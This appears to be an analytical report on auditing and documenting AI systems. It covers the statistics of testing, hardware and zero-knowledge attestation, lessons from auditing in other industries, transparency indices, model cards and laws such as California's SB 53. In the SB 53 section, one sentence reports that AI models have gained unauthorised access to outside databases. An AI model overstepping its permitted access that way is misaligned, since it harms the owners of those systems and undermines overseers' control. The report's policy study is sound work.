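If an auditor runs 3,000 tests that resemble real use and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the system fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses. This is because a system that fails at a rate of p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing every test, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. At that rate, the system would fail about 10,000 times in 10 million uses.

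If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of tests. To show that a system fails no more than once in a million uses, an auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Deliberately searching for inputs that cause failures can find rare ones much faster, and white-box access often helps. But the auditor can't use such a search to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter failures.

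All these calculations assume an honest sample, and any audit is weaker evidence if the auditee can recognise it or choose the data.

### Why findings expire

Developers may change a model during an audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that over 20 business days a model can change so much that the auditor's version is too different from the one released. A longer audit is more thorough but leaves more time for such changes.

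Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools, can greatly affect performance even if the model itself doesn't change. An auditor may correctly find that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, but that finding may no longer hold if the developer gives the model better tools a month later.

A finding can also stop being true when only the users change. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 60% of applicants who hold a certain software certificate and 20% of those who don't, whatever their age. At the audited employer, half of each age group holds the certificate, so the tool shortlists 40% of each group. The vendor then sells the same tool to an employer where 70% of younger applicants hold the certificate but only 30% of older ones do. The tool shortlists 48% of younger applicants and 32% of older ones there. The older group's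 rate is two-thirds of the younger group's, which fails the four-fifths rule.

An audit report needs to identify the version of the model, the software around it and the people it was tested on. Without these details, a buyer cannot tell whether the report's findings still apply.

### Confirming a test with secure hardware

Developers may refuse to give an auditor their model, and auditors may refuse to show developers their test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's operator should not be able to look into. The procedure has four steps:

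1. The developer and the auditor each check that the hardware is genuine and runs the agreed software. They then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
2. The hardware runs the test and computes a hash of the model, the test code and the data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The hardware signs a statement that links these hashes to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
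4. When someone later uses the model on such hardware, they can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

The last step addresses part of the expiry problem by letting users see whether they are getting the model the auditor tested. It would not alert them to a change in the applicants.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues used a small model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and had to compress it to fit. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor. The secure version cost 21.7 times as much to run as the one on the graphics processor, though Schnabl and colleagues expected newer hardware to reduce this to about five times. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems.

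*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to individual decisions. If a public agency used AI to help score a grant proposal, the hardware would sign a record of the model, the scoring rules, the proposal and the result. An appeals body could then check that the agency used the model it had declared and that nobody changed the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that the record could not show whether the score was fair.

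### Confirming a test with a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model or requiring the auditor to trust special hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to confirm the accuracy or fairness scores of models whose parameters stayed private.

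In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a version for large language models. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the test and sends the auditor the score with a proof.

The proof turns the model's calculations into polynomial equations, which the auditor checks at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false score would almost certainly fail the check.

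Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check each proof in under half a second. These figures are for a text of 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words, and they add up the times for separate operations instead of timing a complete audit. At 131 seconds each, 3,000 proofs would take four and a half days on one processor. This might be acceptable for an annual audit, but the largest models would take longer. In April 2026 Bicakci still considered such proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

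Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs make it much harder to lie about a test result, but they cannot confirm that the auditor chose the right test, so someone still has to judge whether the result matters. The vendor that left 40 unreadable CVs out of its calculation could have produced a valid proof of the 83% ratio it reported. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a proof as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use.

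### Security and secrecy

Charnock and colleagues describe developers' concerns about giving auditors deeper access. A leak could expose the model or weaknesses in its safeguards. Auditors who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time.

| Concern | Arrangement offered | Remaining difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone copies the model | The auditor runs white-box tests remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers | An auditor might reconstruct parts of the model from the results |
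| Sensitive documents leak | On-site reading rooms, temporary accounts, records of what the auditor opened, confidentiality agreements | A broad agreement could also stop the auditor from publishing important findings |
| Know-how reaches a competitor | Conflict-of-interest rules, and access only to what the task requires | Auditors cannot forget what they have learned |
| Audits take up staff time | A dedicated contact person and standard terms | Small developers may have nobody to spare |

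Casper and colleagues argue that such measures can reduce the risk to a level comparable to that posed by a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. This shows that inspectors can work at very sensitive sites, but the agency's inspectors are backed by an international legal system. Casper and colleagues admit that, without outside legal backing, AI companies may find it harder to enforce confidentiality on visiting auditors than on employees.

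Remote white-box access seems the most promising compromise for frontier models, but nobody has yet built an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for every test an auditor might want to run. Developers will sometimes have good reason to refuse a request, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over refusals, similar to what Margoni and King propose for trade secrets.

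These arrangements do little for people the developer has not invited. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, but that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society groups no comparable right. Unless a developer cooperates, these groups can usually study only the public product and whatever data they collect themselves.

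## Evidence from auditing and certification in other industries

An auditor with full access to a hiring tool may still write a lenient report if the vendor chose and is paying them. Economists predict this leniency, but researchers can rarely check for it in AI because most systems have no independent record of how safe or fair they are. Some other industries have such records. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers compared auditors' reports on factory pollution with a second set of measurements.

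### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court set up an audit scheme for highly polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

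*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the scheme, so auditors were presumably skipping measurements. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and industry went to court to have the scheme abolished for that reason, but lost.

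The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year trial, in 2009 and 2010, with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
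- Re-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning their auditors, which allowed a direct comparison.

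| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Compliance overstated by | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while re-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. This suggests that auditors invented readings just below the limit, which cost nothing to produce and were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. Some of this continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' readings but only 14% of re-checks were in the same range.

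Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one. The change in reporting therefore did not come only from more honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured actual pollution and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. For organic waste in water, at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the team belongs, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

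This result is less solid than the one on honesty. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Several extremely dirty plants in the old-system group also widened the gap between the groups. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have reduced their pollution but stayed above the limit.

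Honest reports apparently changed behaviour only where a plant had a severe penalty to fear, and the regulator's pattern of enforcement probably explains why. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% when pollution was just above the limit.

### Which part of the treatment worked?

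The trial cannot show which parts of the package mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, even with re-checks. Auditors whom nobody monitored could accept a higher fee and keep inventing readings.

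Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay had an effect, although anything else that changed then could also explain the rise. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if they had recently had a surprise re-check at one, which suggests that re-checks have some effect even without the other changes. The trial offers no comparable evidence about random assignment or central payment, the two parts that deal most directly with who chooses and pays the auditor.

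The results could also fade. The trial ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period auditors might start colluding with the people who re-check them. They estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

Gujarat kept this approach after the trial. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment. But *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, points out that a government official's report overrides an auditor's if they conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. The students worry that companies will pay for audits that officials can disregard. An override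 could be useful if officials took better measurements, as the re-checkers did in the trial. But unless the audits are published, outsiders cannot tell whether an official was right to override one.

### Could a regulator copy the trial for hiring tools?

A regulator could copy most of this approach for bias audits. It could assign accredited auditors at random, pay them from a levy on vendors, and have a second auditor recalculate one in five results from the original logs. The second check would expose omissions like the 40 unreadable CVs, and the first auditor would lose money for overlooking them.

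AI audits are easier to re-check than pollution audits in one respect. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so two honest readings taken ten days apart will differ. A vendor can store the exact version of its tool, and a second auditor who runs it on the same applications should get nearly the same scores. But the standard for AI tools is less settled. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, whereas a tool can pass the four-fifths rule and still treat people unfairly. Missing data on age or ethnicity would also make some re-checks impossible.

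### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

Certification can attract untrustworthy applicants as well as produce inaccurate reports. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular websites. The study used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads on test machines to look for spyware.

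| | Sites tested | Untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less for displaying the seal. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

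TRUSTe relied heavily on companies' descriptions of their own practices. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. When an early version of the study circulated, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all certified sites had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with the study, because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict how much email a site could send or what its downloads contained. A site could improve its privacy policy, earn the seal and keep sending its users large amounts of junk mail.

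The study's main weakness as a test of TRUSTe's honesty is that it measured sites against criteria TRUSTe had not promised to enforce. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Buyers could misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, had only three untrustworthy sites out of 287, which Edelman attributes to its more thorough checks. But the numbers are so small that the difference from other sites could be chance, and among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that certified sites were less trustworthy than others. The scheme also struggled to grow. It had issued just 631 certificates, applicants faced a backlog, and it later stopped accepting new ones. Thorough AI audits could also be hard to expand if there are too few people to do them.

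The study would be hard to repeat for AI. SiteAdvisor could test any public website without permission, and researchers could do something similar with public chatbots, but a hiring tool is usually available only to customers. Researchers would also need many certified and uncertified products of the same kind.

### Do firms follow the practices they are certified for?

ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management) are the closest precedents for ISO/IEC 42001 because they are also used to certify an organisation's processes.

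In a study published in 2006, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed 172 firms in China with certificates from the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001. Some firms used the certified practices in their daily work, while others treated them more as a display for outsiders. Firms took the standard more seriously when their customers cared about it, monitored them and could punish them for neglecting it. Because the firms described their own behaviour, the survey may well understate how many ignored the standard.

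The evidence on results is more encouraging. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared emissions at more than 3,000 large US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Those with ISO 14001 certificates had reduced their pollution more than the others, even after adjustments for past emissions and violations. However, managers who already intended to cut pollution may have been more likely to seek a certificate. The two studies are compatible, since certified firms can do better on average even if many of them follow the standard only superficially.

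Researchers could compare emissions because US facilities had to report them whether or not they were certified. AI has no such record of outcomes. A study could check whether a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holds the required meetings and signs the required forms, but showing that the company's systems cause less harm would be much harder. Given the Chinese survey's findings, buyers could already ask a certified vendor for evidence that it uses its procedures, and make the contract depend on the answer.

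### Auditing the auditors

Many industries have had trouble with auditors who depend on the companies they check. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research with AI in mind. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Financial auditors tended to do worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later.

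The best-known audit failure in finance involved the energy company Enron, which paid the firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Enron's accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States and can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies.

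Some foreign governments did not let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States and found better audits where the board could inspect the auditor than where it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

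These are indirect measures. An auditor worried about inspections might issue more warnings without being right more often, and nobody re-audited the companies to check. Countries that kept inspectors out may also differ from the others in other ways. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but the work it covers is much closer to an AI audit because professionals have to interpret complicated records rather than just read an instrument.

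Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. It would have few audits to oversee at first, so its staff could probably review every one. But they would have little to compare each audit with, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors have detailed standards and thousands of earlier audits.

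Another common proposal is to change auditors regularly, but the evidence for it is mixed. US law requires the partner in charge of a company's audit to be replaced after some years. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits overall, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, as one would expect if the new partner noticed old mistakes. But new auditors also have to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated settings. This seems right for frontier AI, because an auditor might need months to understand how a large developer trains, tests and releases its models.

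### A certified implant filled with industrial silicone

Some 300,000 women around the world received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German firm TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body under EU law, had approved the company's quality system. In 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. A court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

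TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never had the implants tested or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. Mas admitted telling staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the rules at the time did not generally oblige notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that the bodies had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. A new EU regulation, adopted the same year, requires an unannounced visit to manufacturers like PIP at least once every five years.

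PIP's case is worrying because most conditions for a good audit were present. The approved gel was a settled standard, a laboratory could tell it from industrial silicone, and implants, unlike software, are not updated after sale. The audits failed because PIP controlled what its auditors saw. Raji and colleagues describe milder versions of the same problem. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspections. Audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

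Notified bodies that certify AI systems under the EU's AI Act could face the same problem. Just as an auditor could buy an implant from a hospital and cut it open, an AI auditor could get access to a system through an ordinary customer, without the developer's knowledge, and compare it with the version in the technical file.

### How far the analogy goes

Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for third-party audits share the conflict of interest they found in Gujarat. The American schemes for frontier AI have this conflict, because developers choose their own auditors. AI also lacks some protections that are routine elsewhere. In the US audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, auditors always had some way to see confidential information, and they always needed accreditation if the audited company chose and paid them. In the Gujarat trial, the same audit firms reported more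 honestly when they had reason to, which suggests that honest audits don't require unusually virtuous auditors.

The strongest argument against the analogy is that Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution. They had standard instruments and procedures, and the trial gave them a reason to use them. An honest auditor of a frontier model may still not know whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

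| | Pollution in Gujarat | Bias in a hiring tool | Catastrophic risk from a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone measure the true value? | Yes, by repeating the reading | Largely, with full logs and data on age or ethnicity | No, only estimate it from tests and judgement |
| Is there a settled standard? | A legal limit for each pollutant | A common ratio, which does not prove fairness | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
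| Is the product stable? | Fairly, though readings vary | One version is, but updates and new applicants change the result | No, a finding can mislead within days or weeks |
| Are there enough auditors? | Yes, more wanted to take part than the trial needed | Some, of uneven quality | Very few |

Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky in the last column. If a second auditor's opinion replaced the re-check, auditors would earn the most by agreeing with each other. Two auditors who used the same inadequate test would both get the full bonus, and one who found a danger the other had missed would lose money. Random assignment is also less attractive with so few specialists, because a developer could get an auditor who knows little about the relevant risk, and each new auditor is another possible source of leaks.

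These objections rule out copying the whole Gujarat system for catastrophic risk, but much of it is still usable. Even a frontier audit includes questions of fact, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described, whether it left out any results, and whether customers are using the version that the auditor examined. A second team could re-check a random sample of these and penalise auditors who got them wrong. Paying auditors centrally does not require measuring risk. As in Gujarat, though, more truthful reports may do little to change companies' behaviour unless a regulator is prepared to act on the worst of them.

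## Studies of how much is documented and what documentation changes

Several research teams have measured how much companies and governments publish about their AI systems. A few others have tested whether a datasheet, a model card or a certification label changes what people notice, download or trust, but these experiments are far less thorough than the studies of what is published.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

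The most detailed count covers foundation models, another name for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Since 2023 a group of academics has scored the companies that build them on 100 indicators worth one point each. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies on the model that was their flagship in May 2025. The indicators cover three areas:

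- What went into the model (34 indicators), such as the largest sources of licensed data, the energy used in training and the total cost.
- The model and its release (30), such as its architecture, the results of risk tests and whether outsiders could repeat them.
- What happens after release (36), such as how many people use the model, which incidents of misuse have occurred and which government contracts are the largest.

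Seven companies wrote their own reports answering all 100 questions, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Company | Score | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
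| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | The company |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | The company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | The researchers |
| Google | 41 | Both | The company |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | The company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | The company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | The researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | The company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | The researchers |
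| Mistral | 18 | Both | The researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | The researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Both | The researchers |

The top three scores raised the average to 41, while the median was 35. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask more questions than consumers because they take on some of the risks of the models they build on. This fits the economic theory that sellers disclose more when buyers notice missing information.

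Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because only the company can supply facts it has never published. But the companies that declined to write a report may also be generally more secretive. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the company has released its code, the companies that wrote their own reports still scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5.

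### What stays hidden

Companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the size and make-up of their training data, 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' effects after release. They earned 69% for acceptable-use policies, and all 13 published their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Publishing terms of use takes little effort and can help a company in court.

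Test results were common, but readers usually could not check them. Twelve companies published results on their model's capabilities, but only two of them released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Four companies reported risk test results when they released their model, and only IBM made such tests repeatable. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material had also been in the training data, an overlap that can inflate scores.

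Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits and competition discourage companies from describing their data and computing power. They also note that IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model, so companies can disclose this information if they choose to. But IBM may have had less to lose than frontier developers, whose methods rivals would be much keener to copy. IBM estimated that a small model in the same family had cost $10 million to build, which is very little by frontier developers' standards.

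The index is an imperfect measure of what outsiders know. The scores reflect disclosure, so a company could earn a point with a false answer. It can also earn a point for energy use by naming the cloud supplier that holds the figure. Some public information is also hard to find. When the researchers used an AI agent to search the same sources, it found relevant material they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on eight. An employer comparing suppliers is unlikely to search as carefully as the researchers or the agent.

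### Are companies becoming more secretive?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company no longer gets credit for describing its model's abilities as "text generation". All four companies that joined the index in 2025 scored below average. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

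Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only five or six points. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is that some companies have stopped publishing information they used to disclose. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Meta used to publish the type and number of chips it trained on, but for its newer model it gave only the type and released no technical report. These examples do not depend on the choice of indicators, but they are too few to show how much disclosure has declined overall.

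### What 32,000 model cards contain

The index covers a handful of large companies, while *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers Hugging Face, a website where anybody can share a model. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card, which gives at least a basic description of the model. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

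The cards themselves were thin. Software searched each one for keywords that indicate a particular section:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even these figures overstate how much the cards document, because a section counts however little it contains. Test results were a recognisable theme in about a quarter of the evaluation sections, or roughly 4% of all cards. Results also tended to be averages over a whole test set, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had designed model cards largely to show how a model performs for different groups. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 were standard text from tools that build models automatically, which leaves only 97 cards out of more than 32,000 with one that a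 person might have written.

The share of cards with a training section was rising slowly, but the share with a limitations or evaluation section was falling. Many of the models were probably student exercises or experiments that nobody would use for anything important, which makes the gaps less alarming. But fewer than half of the 100 most popular models had an evaluation section, which is more worrying. The data are now four years old and don't show whether the new laws have changed developers' habits.

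### California's first year

In both counts, companies largely chose for themselves what to disclose. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), reviewed the law a year after it passed and describes it as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasoning behind them, and government bodies get some power to check the claims.

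Singer and colleagues leave some basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. They note that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Many such break-ins may fall outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

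Developers also have to send confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from the AI they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate these risks if no outsider can check its account, and that SB 53 does not directly require outside evaluation. But the paper argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because they must publish a framework describing how they handle risks from internal use, and regulators could use it against them if their claims proved false.

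The argument is reasonable, but it depends on somebody discovering the truth. Outsiders cannot test a model that never leaves the company, so discovery might take a whistleblower or a serious accident. Outsiders also need to know which version of a framework was in force at the time. Researchers have begun to measure changes that developers make without announcing them, as in *Silent Revision* (2026).

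A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a developer may rationally prefer to break such a law, because the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while an honest list of datasets could help others bring a copyright or privacy case. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. That equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations. The EU's AI Act gives companies a much stronger reason to comply, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

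### Canada's register of government AI

Some governments now publish lists of the AI systems they use. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. For *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries. Each entry gives the system's name, purpose, users, status, data sources and developer, and whether it uses personal information.

According to the register, about 86% of the systems are for internal use, mainly to save staff time. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. Departments built 43% of the systems themselves and bought 38% from vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About a fifth use personal information. The Canada Border Services Agency's tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system on the register.

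Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and others offer only phrases such as "internal documents". Departments describe their own systems, mostly in terms of speed, accuracy and workload. In some entries they acknowledge that a system is only a pilot, but many entries do not mention errors. Few explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or when they should overrule it. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear, and a reader cannot tell whether the rest have no AI or have not reported it.

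Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes AI visible without giving people a way to contest it. This is a fair criticism of the entries, but it understates the value of a list, since a traveller who does not know that a risk-scoring tool exists has no reason to ask how it works. The register also does not have to contain everything, because federal agencies must complete a separate impact assessment before they deploy a system that automates decisions. Das and colleagues studied how departments described their systems rather than how the systems worked, so their findings cannot show whether any of the omissions concealed a fault.

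### Do better model cards attract users?

Liang and colleagues tested whether good model cards attract more users, as they should if users value documentation. They chose 42 popular Hugging Face models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that received no new card.

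The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly.

The experiment is weak evidence that better model cards raise downloads, as Liang and colleagues partly recognise when they call for larger trials. They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both batches, and would also have affected the comparison models. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since a few models with unusual weeks can easily move an average of 16 models.

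Downloads are also an odd measure of a model card's success. Suppose a new card shows that a model performs badly on older people's CVs, and half of the employers who read it choose another model. The card would have done what Mitchell and colleagues intended, but the drop in downloads would count as a failure in the experiment.

### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

In a study published in 2021, Karen Boyd tested whether documentation helps engineers notice ethical problems in a dataset. Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while solving a task with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. Eleven of them also received a datasheet for the dataset. Those engineers opened and referred to the datasheet, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

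This is encouraging, because an engineer who spots a problem before training a model can still fix it easily. But the sample was small, and the engineers knew that a researcher was listening. An engineer at a company with a deadline may notice that a dataset lacks older applicants and use it anyway. The experiment also could not establish how well a datasheet works when its author has a reason to leave the problem out.

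### Do certification labels deserve the trust they create?

In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 members of the public and surveyed 302 others about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased people's stated trust and their willingness to use the AI at both low and high stakes, with a larger effect at high stakes. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more easily than doubts about how well the AI performed.

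More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, meaning that people rely more on good systems than on bad ones because of a real difference between them. The survey measured how much people trusted a labelled system, and a worthless label could produce the same increase.

Suppose that people use a system 70% of the time when they see a label and 30% of the time when they don't. The strict and lenient auditors from the earlier example both pass 95% of safe systems, but the strict auditor passes 5% of unsafe systems and the lenient one passes 40%. A third organisation sells its label to everybody.

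| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor | Label for anyone who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of safe systems | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| Use of unsafe systems | 32% | 46% | 70% |

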